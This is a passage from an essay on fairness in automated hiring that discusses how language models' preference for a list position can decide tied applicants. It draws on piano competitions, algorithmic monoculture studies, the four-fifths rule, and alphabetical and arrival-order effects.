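Openness is a different requirement. A secret draw can have equal odds, but B can't check them. If a recruiter says afterwards that chance decided, B has only his word that he didn't run the comparison three times. Spiekermann's point raises another problem, because a fair draw can hardly help B accept losing if she believes the firm judged her worse. Both problems are reasons to tell applicants about a draw in advance, but they don't show that a silent firm gave B less than an equal chance.

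### Pianists who draw for their turn

The Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium has about 85 entrants, and the organisers openly draw the order of performance at random before it begins. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, explains that the order stays the same through every stage. In the final, two pianists perform on each of six evenings. Each finalist has only a week to learn a new concerto that the jury hasn't heard before either.

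The draw affects the result, though it is only supposed to settle the timetable. Ginsburgh found that, among the 132 finalists of eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991, those who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to finish near the top. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* also reports a statistically significant effect of the day of performance, especially for pianists. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, found that playing later in the week or later in the day brought better rankings, a pattern called a recency effect in language models.

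Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, also used the random draw to study whether a high ranking itself helps a pianist's career. Pianists who rank highly have more successful careers, but that could simply be because they play better. The order of performance changed a pianist's rank without changing how good she was, so the researchers could use it to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of talent.

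The method first estimates how much of each pianist's rank can be predicted from her place in the order, then tests whether this predicted rank is related to her later success. Chance assigned the order, so pianists with a worse predicted rank because they played first are, on average, no less talented than the others. If they also have less successful careers, the likely cause is the rank itself. In Ginsburgh's account of the work, success means how many of three record catalogues list the pianist and how highly twelve music critics rate her.

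An earlier version of the study, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), reports that high scores affect later success. A pianist's career can therefore suffer because of the draw for playing order. This finding calls for some caution because Ginsburgh also used gender to predict rank. That method assumes that a pianist's gender affects her recordings and reviews only through her rank, which seems doubtful. The effect of playing order on the ranking doesn't depend on this assumption.

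*Save the last dance for me*, a study of jury evaluations, points out that a random draw gives candidates an equal chance of the preferred positions but does not reduce the effect of those positions. A jury will probably still rank a pianist lower if she is drawn to play first.

Even so, she has less to complain about than B. She knew that there would be a draw, she entered anyway, and all her rivals took the same risk. But agreeing to a random order isn't the same as agreeing that the order should affect her marks. A pianist who entered before anyone had studied the effect might reasonably have thought that the draw only decided which evening she would play. The organisers could make her acceptance more meaningful by telling entrants what researchers have found about the effect of playing order. An employer could do the same for applicants, although someone who needs a job may feel less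 free to withdraw than a pianist choosing between competitions.

The organisers could also give less weight to small differences. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, suggest that prize-givers select perhaps five candidates and reward them equally without ranking them. Broome would presumably approve, because people with equal claims would get equal shares rather than chances as a substitute. An employer could treat a shortlist this way, but could not divide a single vacancy among the candidates.

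The pianists also accept the draw because somebody has to play first, and the jury can't forget the final and hear it again in another order. The draw is a fair way to decide who bears a disadvantage that the organisers can't easily remove. A firm that can rerun its model with the files swapped can't justify a random order this way, though it can still hold a lottery for applicants who remain tied.

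## When many deciders share the same slot preference

So far B has lost one job at one firm. She will probably apply to others, and if many of them use software that favours the same slot, she could keep losing for the same reason. Creel and Hellman think that a single arbitrary rejection does not wrong her, but that repeated ones can.

### Why repeated exclusion needs a justification

Their second argument runs roughly as follows:

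1. Shutting someone out of many important opportunities harms her seriously enough to need a justification.
2. A tool that serves its users' aims badly provides none.
3. So when many employers rely on such a tool and it keeps shutting out the same person, nothing justifies her exclusion.

They defend the first premise only briefly, pointing out that quite different moral theories support it. Someone who can't get hired anywhere may be unable to develop her abilities, have too few options to choose her own way of life, or end up at the bottom of a social hierarchy. The harm is worse the more opportunities she loses and the more they matter.

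Arbitrariness is secondary in this argument. An accurate tool that kept the same person out of every job would also need a justification, and Creel and Hellman doubt that helping employers pursue their aims would always be enough. An arbitrary tool is harder to defend because it doesn't give employers that help.

Software can learn an accidental pattern. In one classic example, a program that seemed to tell wolves from dogs was relying on snow in the background, because photographers often take pictures of wolves in winter. A hiring program could likewise learn to mark down graduates of Williams College if the few in its training data happened to have terrible ratings as employees. A Williams graduate would then be marked down at every firm that used the program, because her degree is on every application she sends.

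When B applies to another firm, her slot depends on that firm's list. A shared preference for the first slot therefore excludes her repeatedly only if something keeps putting her second on different firms' lists.

### Ten employers

Suppose B applies to ten firms. Each compares her with a different, equally good rival, and the candidate in the favoured slot wins 90% of the time. Assume that, given B's slots, the results at the ten firms are independent.

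If the firms shuffle the files separately, B again has a 50% chance at each firm, and the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that a single coin toss decides her slot for all ten firms. Half the time she gets the bad slot everywhere, and half the time the good one. The chance that all ten reject her is

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.174

or about 17%.

| | Fresh slot at each firm | Same slot at all ten |
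|---|---|---|
| Average number of rejections | 5 | 5 |
| All ten firms reject her | 0.1% | 17% |
| At least nine reject her | 1.1% | 37% |
| All ten firms choose her | 0.1% | 17% |

B can expect five rejections either way, so an auditor who looked only at average rejection rates couldn't tell the two arrangements apart. But with one slot for all ten firms, some people are rejected by nearly every firm and others by almost none.

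The gap is also large with more rivals. If each firm compares five equally good applicants, and the four unfavoured slots share the remaining 10% chance of selection, B's chance of ten rejections is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, when each firm shuffles the applicants separately, and about 62% when B keeps one randomly drawn slot at all ten firms.

The independence assumption matters a lot. If B faced the same rival every time, and all ten firms sent the same prompt to the same model at temperature 0, they would nearly always get the same answer. With a fixed slot, her ten applications would then effectively be one application, and her chance of losing all ten would be about 50%. A model that undervalued something in B's file would also make her lose more often at every firm, regardless of her slot.

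The firms must also share a slot preference. Suppose five of them use models that favour the first slot and five use models that favour the last. If B has the same slot everywhere, she is at a disadvantage at five firms and has an advantage at the other five, so her chance of losing all ten is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 1 in 170,000. Variety among models then protects her against losing all ten even better than shuffling would. If each firm shuffles the order afresh, a shared preference makes no difference, because B's chance is 50% at each firm anyway.

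It is unclear how often real employers meet both conditions. Firms that buy the same product, with the same model and prompt, probably share a slot preference, but firms that buy different products may not, because models differ in which slot they favour.

An applicant can keep the same slot from firm to firm if every firm sorts by something that stays the same, such as the applicant's name. A programming mistake can have the same effect. Developers often fix the random seed so that they can reproduce a program's results. If the software resets that seed before each comparison of two files, it will either always swap them or never swap them, so the final order will depend only on the order the database supplied.

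### Evidence that software rejects the same people

Algorithmic monoculture means that many deciders rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field contains the same plant. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled the idea in 2021. As Hedden and Raghavan describe the model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own algorithm or a more accurate one available to both. Each firm can be better off with the shared algorithm whatever the other does. Even so, the two people hired can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own algorithms, because two independent judgments contain more information than one judgment used twice.

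Systemic rejection occurs when every decider to whom a person applies rejects her. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, looked for it in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 of the employer's current staff had played the games. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics didn't recommend those who scored below 0.5. The researchers count this as a rejection because the employer was unlikely to consider the applicant further. On average, the models rejected about 42% of applications.

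The researchers compared each applicant's results with a baseline that assumes the firms decide independently. For someone who applied to firms X, Y and Z, the baseline is the product of the three firms' rejection rates, which is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected.

However many applications people made, they failed at every position they applied for more often than the baseline predicts. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% failed at all four. If every position rejected exactly 42% of applicants independently, the figure would be 0.42⁴, or about 3%. Of those who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

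The excess doesn't have to come from the software. Imagine that half of all applicants are strong and every employer rejects them 20% of the time, while the other half are weak and every employer rejects them 64% of the time. The average rejection rate is 42%. Even if the employers decide quite independently, the share whom four employers all reject is

0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.64⁴ ≈ 0.085

or 8.5%, which isn't far from the 10% that the researchers observed. The calculation has the same form as the one for B's fixed slot. Anything that stays with an applicant from firm to firm makes her rejections cluster, whether it is a lack of skill, a quirk of the software or a place in a list.

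For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline predicted that 57.7% of invented applicants with two applications would hear from neither employer, close to the actual figure of 58.2%. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

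But Kline and colleagues had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Since none of the invented applicants was much weaker than the others, one would expect their rejections by different employers to look independent, even if real applicants' rejections did not. Kline and colleagues also rarely sent the same résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same name and certain other details as one person. The contrast fits the idea that shared software causes systemic rejection, but it doesn't rule out differences in ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

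The researchers obtained scores for 939 applicants from 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful applicant passed with 52 of them. They also simulated people who applied more widely, but only for jobs connected to those they had really chosen. An applicant in this simulation needed 25 applications to bring her chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the outcomes had been independent.

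The averages also hid larger differences between groups in some positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In about 11% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin.

### Whether language models agree too much

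Employers who buy different language models may still get similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

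They also had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job description, they would have picked the same top quarter, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview.

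Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how to interpret agreement between models. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, so that each of two models has a 90% chance of getting them right, and half are hard, so that each has a 10% chance. The models will then be both right or both wrong 82% of the time, though neither affects the other. Since each model is right about half the questions overall, one might expect a figure of only 50% if they were independent.

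When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the two question sets Kim and colleagues had used, the excess correlation shrank sharply and sometimes became slightly negative. They don't conclude that monoculture is an illusion, because they had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If similar models all fail a question because of a shared fault, the method will classify the question as hard. OpenAI's models, for example, didn't seem correlated when the researchers compared them only with each other, but did when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

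Their reanalysis covers the multiple-choice questions, not the résumés, but hiring has the same ambiguity. A résumé that every model rejects may be weak, or similar training may have led the models to underrate it.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) traced some of the agreement to post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. They had ten models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, testing a version of each model from before post-training and one from after it. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If the models had decided by independent coin flips, the share would have been about 1%.

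The main cause seems to be that the later versions agree more about qualifications, which employers would want. But the models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

None of these studies measures the effect of slots. The pymetrics models and those in Kim and colleagues' hiring test scored each applicant separately, so the applicants were not presented in any order. Bone and colleagues compared applicants in pairs, but ran every comparison equally often in both orders and averaged the results. In their test, a model that always picked the first applicant would choose each applicant exactly half the time, and so would never count towards excluding anyone. If post-training weakened the models' slot preferences, this could explain part of the rise in exclusion.

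### Whether anyone is worse off for jobs

Hedden and Raghavan question whether monoculture excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next firm using the same algorithm, because the first firm's choice has left the pool and the runner-up may now rank first.

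Suppose ten equally good engineers compete for nine jobs, and the firms hire one after another, each choosing whoever is in the first slot on its list. If every firm lists the remaining engineers alphabetically, the last engineer in the alphabet is certain to be left without a job. If every firm shuffles its list instead, one engineer will still be left without a job, but each has a 10% chance of being that person.

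The difference grows over time. Hedden and Raghavan consider a simple case where all jobs last a year and everyone then applies again. Against the worry that the same people would keep losing, they point out that any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent performance. But a slot that depends on a name doesn't change with either. The engineer at the end of the list could be jobless every year while remaining as good as the others. With fresh shuffles, her chance of being left out five years in a row would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

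Hedden and Raghavan also discuss a manuscript in which Creel develops the argument from scale. Roughly, people whom a system excludes everywhere can reasonably reject it if an easy alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just move it to someone else. Shuffling takes very little effort. In a single year it only moves the loss from the last engineer to another, but over several years it divides the loss among them, which seems to be the kind of alternative Creel requires.

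Another of Hedden and Raghavan's replies is weaker when slots decide between applicants. Some people object that monoculture gives each applicant a chance of either 0 or 1, when fairness calls for something in between. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants usually differ in merit, so perhaps the job should go to the best. But when a slot breaks a tie, the system has detected no difference in merit between the applicants, so this defence of extreme chances doesn't apply.

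Having the same slot with every decider does have some advantages for applicants as a whole. Hedden and Raghavan compare monoculture to school admissions in which all the schools break ties with a single lottery instead of separate ones. A student with a good number can get into many schools and pick her favourite. In the simulated job market of Kim and colleagues, applicants who found a job liked it better, on average, when all the firms used the same model. Those with offers also had more of them to choose from.

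Separate draws also favor people who can send more applications. Kim and colleagues found that applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model. If B has little time to apply because she is caring for someone, fresh shuffles keep her from always getting a bad slot, but they also give more chances to rivals who can apply more often.

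### Choosing a model at random

Creel and Hellman propose using randomness as a remedy. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them well qualified. One model recommends nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another, equally accurate, recommends nine but misses Alice. If every firm uses the first model, they all miss Juan. Creel and Hellman suggest keeping both models and picking one at random for each decision, which is called a random classifier ensemble. If ten firms do this, the chance that all ten miss Juan is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

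This figure is the same as the one for B with fresh shuffles. Shuffling the files while leaving the slot preference in place spreads rejections in much the same way, which is a difficulty for the view that the slot preference is purely a defect.

Suppose ten firms share a model that wrongly scores candidate B at 4.9, and at each firm she competes with one rival, who scores 5. At temperature 0 and with no slot effect, she loses all ten jobs. If the first slot adds 0.2 to a score, she wins 5.1 to 5 whenever she is listed first, and if each firm shuffles the order independently, her chance of ten rejections falls to 0.1%. If the firms then remove the slot preference, all ten reject her again. But if 4.9 is B's correct score, the slot preference gives her jobs that her rivals would otherwise have won.

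Creel and Hellman have a good reason to prefer their ensemble of models. Each model selects someone because it rates her highly, so the employer has a reason for every choice. A shuffled slot preference adds randomness inside a single model, which they note might not provide such a reason. The ensemble also makes the employer's choices little or no worse if the models are equally accurate, while a slot preference that overturns a correct preference does make the choice worse.

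A slot preference also helps only people the model undervalues by less than the slot bonus. In the example, if B's score were 4.7, she would lose in either slot.

Ensembles spread only the errors that their models don't share. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, many applicants got no interview even when firms drew their models at random. An ensemble of models that all favour the first slot wouldn't help an applicant who always comes last, though shuffling the order would.

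Hedden and Raghavan discuss another ensemble, which averages the models' scores instead of drawing one model at random. Averaging can make decisions more accurate by combining their information, but if every firm uses the average, the remaining errors aren't spread across different people. Ganesh and colleagues note that the public remains sceptical of deliberate randomness in decisions about people, so employers may find averaging easier to explain.

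### Many rejections spread thinly

As a hypothetical example, suppose a vendor's software decides a million hiring contests a year, shuffling the candidates each time, and the slot overturns a preference in 5% of them. Each year, 50,000 people would lose jobs they would otherwise have got. Hardly any of them would lose this way repeatedly.

Creel and Hellman's two arguments imply that this is no further wrong. By the first, a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody, and the second applies only when the software shuts someone out of many opportunities. The harms don't easily add up to a larger complaint, since somebody else got each of the 50,000 jobs. The overall loss is the difference between the better applicants and the slightly worse ones whom the firms hired. That loss could be a good reason for a regulator to act, but the vendor didn't take it from any particular applicant.

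Fresh shuffles also leave a few people very unlucky. If a million people each took part in ten tied contests, about 977 of them would lose all ten. The number would be the same if every employer had tossed its own coin, so the shared software isn't to blame for their losses.

Scale does affect the cost of preventing each loss. Testing whether order matters, and rewriting the software if it does, takes roughly the same work for ten contests as for a million. If the work costs $20,000, a firm that holds ten contests pays $2,000 per contest, while the vendor, with a million, pays two cents. Running extra prompts would still add a small cost to each contest.

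If a decider's duty to an applicant depends partly on the effort required, as seemed plausible for the duty of consideration, B has a stronger claim against the vendor than against a small firm that wrote its own prompt. Each of the 50,000 would have that claim separately, even if she had lost only once. Anyone who agrees with Creel and Hellman that employers owe applicants no such consideration will see only many small inefficiencies.

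## When list order follows disadvantage

Shuffling the files gives every applicant the same chance of the favoured slot. But some firms keep their files in order of surname or date, and the software may pass them to the model in that order. Although neither order is based on race, sex or background, either could put one group's files lower in the list more often than another's. A model that favours the top of the list would then select that group less often, even if it had no bias about the people themselves.

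### From group to slot to rejection

For this to happen, an applicant's group has to predict her slot, and her slot has to affect whether she is selected. Suppose applicants belong to two equally qualified groups, the Blues and the Greens. Each contest pairs one Blue with one Green, and whoever is in the first slot wins 90% of the time. If the firm's list puts the Blue first in 60% of pairs, the selection rates are

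Blues: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Greens: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

The Greens' rate is 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.72 of the Blues' rate. The gap of 16 percentage points is the product of two numbers:

gap in selection = gap in first-slot share × order effect = (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.16

If either number is zero, the gap disappears. Even a list that always puts the Greens last does them no harm if the model ignores order.

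In 1,000 such contests, 580 Greens lose, compared with 500 if the firm had shuffled the files. Nobody can tell which of the 580 are the extra 80. The second slot also hurts Blues, 360 of whom lose from it. Once the files are in the prompt, a Blue in that slot has the same 10% chance of winning as a Green.

The Greens differ in their chance before anyone knows the slots, which is 42% instead of 50%. If B, our rejected engineer, is a Green and the firm uses this list, she has a complaint about her chances before the draw that she would not have had under an honest shuffle.

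The example exaggerates the effect in one way, because every contest in it is between a Blue and a Green. If the groups are equal in size and the firm pairs people at random, half the contests are between members of the same group, where the slot can't help one group at the other's expense. The rates then become 54% and 46%, and the ratio rises to 0.85.

### The four-fifths rule

Bommasani and colleagues explain that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has a standard test for gaps of this kind. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. The lower rate is called adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Under the guidelines, the test applies to each job separately.

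The Greens' ratio of 0.72 is below the 0.8 line, and a smaller skew in the list would still be enough to bring it down to that line. When the two groups compete head to head, the ratio is 0.8 if the Blues win 1 / 1.8 = 55.6% of contests and the Greens win 44.4%, a gap of 11.1 points. If the order effect is 0.8, a gap in first-slot share of 0.111 / 0.8 = 0.139 produces this result, which means a split of about 57 to 43.

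Weaker slot preferences need a more lopsided list:

| First slot wins | Order effect | Split of first slots that brings the ratio to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 57 to 43 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 61 to 39 |
| 63.5% | 0.27 | 71 to 29 |
| 55% | 0.10 | None: even 100 to 0 isn't enough |

The third row uses the average preference that Rozado found across 22 models. A preference of that size would breach the rule only if the list separated the groups quite sharply, though the Greens would lose some jobs with much less separation.

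The requirement that the difference be unlikely to arise by chance is hard to meet with few contests. By the usual formula, rates of 58% and 42% become statistically significant with about 76 applicants from each group. But that formula assumes people's results are independent, which they aren't when one person can win only if another loses. A more suitable test needs about 150 contests. A firm filling one vacancy will never have that many, so its list could put the Greens at a real disadvantage without any test detecting it.

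A vendor could pool results from many employers, but averages can hide differences between jobs, as they did at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues found that about 26% of Black applicants' applications there had gone to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Pooling could be even more misleading when list position affects the result, because a model may favour the first résumé when the résumés are strong and the last when they are weak. The same list would then help the Blues in a strong field and the Greens in a weak one, and the pooled results could show no difference between the groups.

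### Marking from A to Z

The most detailed evidence on alphabetical order comes from university marking. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) studied a large US university that uses Canvas, a system for collecting and marking students' work. Canvas presents submissions in order of surname unless the marker chooses otherwise. When markers followed that order, students whose surnames began with A came eighth in the queue on average, and those with Z came fortieth.

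Markers gave lower scores as they worked through a queue. The fiftieth to sixtieth submissions scored about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) below the first ten, after the researchers adjusted for differences between markers and for students' backgrounds and academic records. Scores also fell in queues that markers had worked through in a roughly random order, so weaker work from students at the end of the alphabet doesn't fully explain the decline. Later submissions drew more complaints about marks, even among students with the same score, which suggests that marking became less accurate as well as stricter.

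For the few markers who worked from Z to A, the pattern reversed, and students with early surnames lost marks.

The penalty is small. UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), a University of Michigan account of the study, reports that students with surnames from A to E gained 0.3 points out of 100 compared with random order, while those with surnames late in the alphabet lost 0.3. The paper's text puts the loss for surnames from U to Z at 0.15 standard deviations, but its chart shows about 0.015. The smaller figure is more plausible, because 0.3 points would equal 0.15 standard deviations only if the standard deviation on a typical assignment were just two points.

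In the raw data, students with surnames from U to Z had the highest average scores. A university that only compared averages would have concluded that alphabetical order did them no harm. The loss appears only when their scores are compared with those of similar students graded in random order. An employer could make the same mistake with a group that had strong applications, because its selection rate might look normal even if list order had lowered it.

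The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, points out that before marking moved online, markers were probably no fairer to whoever was at the bottom of the pile, but a student's place in the pile kept changing. Software with a fixed default order puts the same students at the bottom nearly every time. Canvas added an option to randomise the order in May 2024, after the company saw a draft of the study, but kept alphabetical order as the default.

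The Canvas study is evidence that an ordinary default setting can turn an order effect into a lasting disadvantage for particular people. It is a poor guide to how strongly a language model will favour a position in a list, because a model doesn't get tired as human markers do.

### Admissions and careers

Alphabetical order may affect selection as well as marks. Jurajda and Münich (2005), in *Admission to Selective Schools, Alphabetically*, analysed 116,479 applications to Czech universities, most of which rejected the majority of applicants. They used test scores and school records to predict each applicant's chance of admission. Among applicants near the borderline, moving from the start of the alphabet to the end lowered the chance of admission by a little over two percentage points, more than the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in mathematics scores. They found no such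 effect among applicants who were very likely or very unlikely to get in.

This is the pattern one would expect if list order broke ties and overturned small preferences. One department at Charles University in Prague announced that it would take the top 30 applicants by test score and settle ties by surname. In most other cases, the researchers didn't know whether or how a faculty used the alphabet. They suggest that committees working down a list become less generous as places run out. As a check, they also tested applicants' first names and found no effect on admission.

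They also found that students with late surnames at selective secondary schools had higher test scores than their classmates with early ones. If a school makes it slightly harder for people at the end of the alphabet to get in, those who do get in will be slightly better on average. An employer could look for the same pattern among its own staff. The published version, Jurajda and Münich (2010), *Admission to selective schools, alphabetically*, concludes only that the evidence is consistent with schools using the alphabet in admissions.

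In academic careers, the order of names on a publication may matter more than the order in which someone reviews files. *What's in a Surname?* (Einav and Yariv, 2006) found that economists with early surname initials were more likely to have tenure at the top ten US departments. Economists usually list names on joint papers alphabetically. Psychologists don't, and the study found no link between initials and tenure in psychology. Beyond academia, Cauley and Zax (2017) report worse outcomes in school and at work for people with later initials.

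### Whether surnames follow ethnicity

None of this shows that alphabetical order harms a particular group. If surnames were distributed the same way in every ethnic group, people at the end of the alphabet would lose out, but no ethnic group would lose more than another. Einav and Yariv's result held after they controlled for ethnicity, religion and country of origin. This makes it better evidence that initials themselves matter, but it doesn't show which groups are more likely to have initials late in the alphabet.

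In Pei and colleagues' data, Asian students accounted for 13.7% of the records with surnames from A to E and 30.7% of those from U to Z. The share of international students rose from 8% to 25%. Black and Hispanic students were slightly more common among the early surnames than the late ones, so a preference for the top of an alphabetical list would tend to help them a little.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter in hiring. The study divides surnames into five bands. Suppose the bands were equal in size and an alphabetical list paired a random Asian student with a random non-Asian student. The Asian student would be listed second about 58% of the time, if we count pairs within the same band as even. The U to Z band is probably smaller than the others. If it held only 10% of the students and the other bands shared the rest equally, the figure would be 56%. If the student listed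 first were chosen 90% of the time, the ratio of Asian to non-Asian selection rates would be 0.77 in the first case, below the four-fifths line, and 0.83 in the second, above it.

Alphabetical order could therefore produce adverse impact, but only barely, and only with a strong slot preference and a student body with many international students. With the 63.5% that Rozado found, the ratio would stay above 0.9 in both cases. It is also unclear whether the list follows disadvantage here or only ethnicity, because Asian students at this university scored slightly higher than comparable white students.

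In the Czech Republic, alphabetical order probably separates groups less. Jurajda and Münich compared the surname initials of Roma people, the country's one sizeable minority, with those of the whole population. They judged the two distributions highly similar, with a correlation of 0.76 between the letters' shares. That allows for some difference, but very few Roma students reach selective schools. An employer therefore can't tell whether alphabetical order is harmful without looking at who applies.

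### Order of arrival

Sorting by date seems less connected to anyone's identity than sorting by name. A well-studied example is arXiv, a website where physicists post new papers. On weekdays it sends readers a list of the latest papers, roughly in the order it received them. The cutoff was 4 p.m. US Eastern time, so a paper submitted just afterwards appeared near the top of the next day's list.

Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers listed first later had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down. Much of this was because authors rushed to submit their better papers just after the cutoff. But papers that reached the top by accident, submitted long after the rush, still had 44% more citations, although their position was visible for only one day.

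The cutoff fell in the middle of the night in much of Asia. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers from Asia were more common in the middle of the lists than at either end. In the two branches of particle physics it examined, papers near the end, like those at the start, did better than those in the middle. In one branch, papers in the middle had a median of 8 citations, compared with 11 for those that were first by accident. Nobody chose the cutoff to disadvantage physicists in Asia, but it made their papers more likely to appear in the worst positions.

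It is harder to say whether this reduced their citations. Papers from Asia had around 30% fewer citations than those from Europe and North America, and position might explain some of that difference. The researchers asked the reverse question, whether geography explained the effect of position, and concluded that it didn't. In the middle of the list, papers from Asia did about as well as the others, which is what we would expect if position were responsible. But among papers that were first by accident, those from Asia had a median of 8 citations against 12 in one branch, and 9 against 13 in the other. Only about 80 papers from Asia were in that group, so neither comparison settles the question.

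Job applicants may also differ in when they apply. Someone with a friend at the firm may hear about a vacancy before it is advertised and apply on the first day. Someone who works long shifts, looks after children or needs help with the form may not finish it until the weekend. But a well-paid engineer who already has a job may also apply late, because they are in no hurry. It seems plausible that late applicants are worse off on average, but this is a guess, and the evidence on physicists' habits does little to support it. An employer could check this in its own records, at least for groups it already monitors.

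Some of these differences would never appear in an adverse impact test. If people who care for relatives tend to apply late, the list can disadvantage them whether or not they are a protected group under the relevant law.

### When the last slot wins

Knowing who applies late isn't enough to know who loses. Applicant-tracking systems differ in which end of the list they put first, and models differ in which slot they favour:

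| | Model favours the first slot | Model favours the last slot |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest application first | Early applicants gain | Late applicants gain |
| Newest application first | Late applicants gain | Early applicants gain |

In the example with the Blues and Greens, a model that favoured the last slot by the same amount would give the Greens 58% of the jobs and the Blues 42%. The ratio would still be 0.72, but the Blues would now be at a disadvantage.

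This makes it unlikely that order effects harm the same group everywhere, and the effects at two employers with opposite preferences may partly offset each other. But it also makes the harm hard to predict, since a new model or a changed default sort could turn a group's advantage into a disadvantage.

None of the studies discussed here follows the whole process in an automated hiring system. To do that, a researcher would need to record where each group's files fell in an employer's list, check whether the software kept that order in the prompt, and rerun the comparisons in other orders to see who lost a place because of their position. Pei and colleagues come closest, since they studied both position and outcome within one system, but the markers were human. For hiring by language model, the evidence that some groups appear lower in lists and the evidence that lower positions change the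 result come from different settings. Multiplying the two effects, as in the calculation for Asian students, indicates a possible effect without measuring the actual one.

### Whether arriving first earns a better slot

A firm that lists the oldest applications first might defend the order as first come, first served, which many people consider fair. The rule has a long history in law. *Queues in Law* (Perry and Zarsky, 2013) cites a US statute of 1860 that required telegraph messages to be "impartially transmitted in the order of their reception", but gave the government's own messages priority.

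John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, deny that arriving first gives anyone a right to be served first. They consider a shopper with two items who pushes in front of you and your full trolley. Her shopping takes one minute and yours takes five, so pushing in reduces your combined waiting time. You would probably still be angry, which suggests that you had a right to your place. But hardly anyone objects to express checkouts, which would also let her be served before you despite arriving later.

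They conclude that queue-jumping is wrong because it breaks the rules of a reasonably just system that everyone else is following. Without such a system, waiting doesn't give anyone a claim. If people start queuing for a scarce drug before the government has decided how to distribute it, the government doesn't have to give it to those at the front.

Suppose B applied a day before A, but the firm listed the newest application first and the model chose A. On this view, A didn't jump a queue, because the firm never said it would prefer early applicants. For the same reason, a firm that lists the oldest application first can't tell a late applicant that earlier applicants earned their better slots.

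Queues do have advantages. John and Millum argue that when people are in similar circumstances, serving them in order of arrival is relatively efficient and almost as fair as a lottery with equal chances. Johann Go defends queues against the charge of injustice and argues that they can also express people's equal status and follow social norms.

The main objection to queues is that the well-off are better at getting to the front. John and Millum cite several writers who object on these grounds to allocating medical care by waiting time, including Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel in a 2009 paper on scarce medical treatments. John and Millum reply that such problems don't rule out queues in general, and that formal lotteries share many of them in practice. For example, someone who never hears about a housing lottery can't enter it.

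This reply doesn't help the firm much. John and Millum claim that a lottery is no fairer than a queue when every order of arrival is equally likely, either in fact or as far as anyone can tell. If the Greens tend to apply later and the firm knows it, neither condition holds. A lottery is also much easier to run here than in most of their cases, because the files are already in the firm's database and applicants don't have to do anything more. Shuffling the files can't help people who missed the deadline, but it keeps the application date from also affecting the chances of those who met it.

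Queues also work best when everyone will be served eventually. The second person in a checkout line waits a few extra minutes, but the second applicant on a list for a single vacancy may not get the job because of that position. *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* (2024) distinguishes between not having enough for everyone and not having enough right now, and argues that lotteries are the best way to allocate chances in cases of real scarcity.

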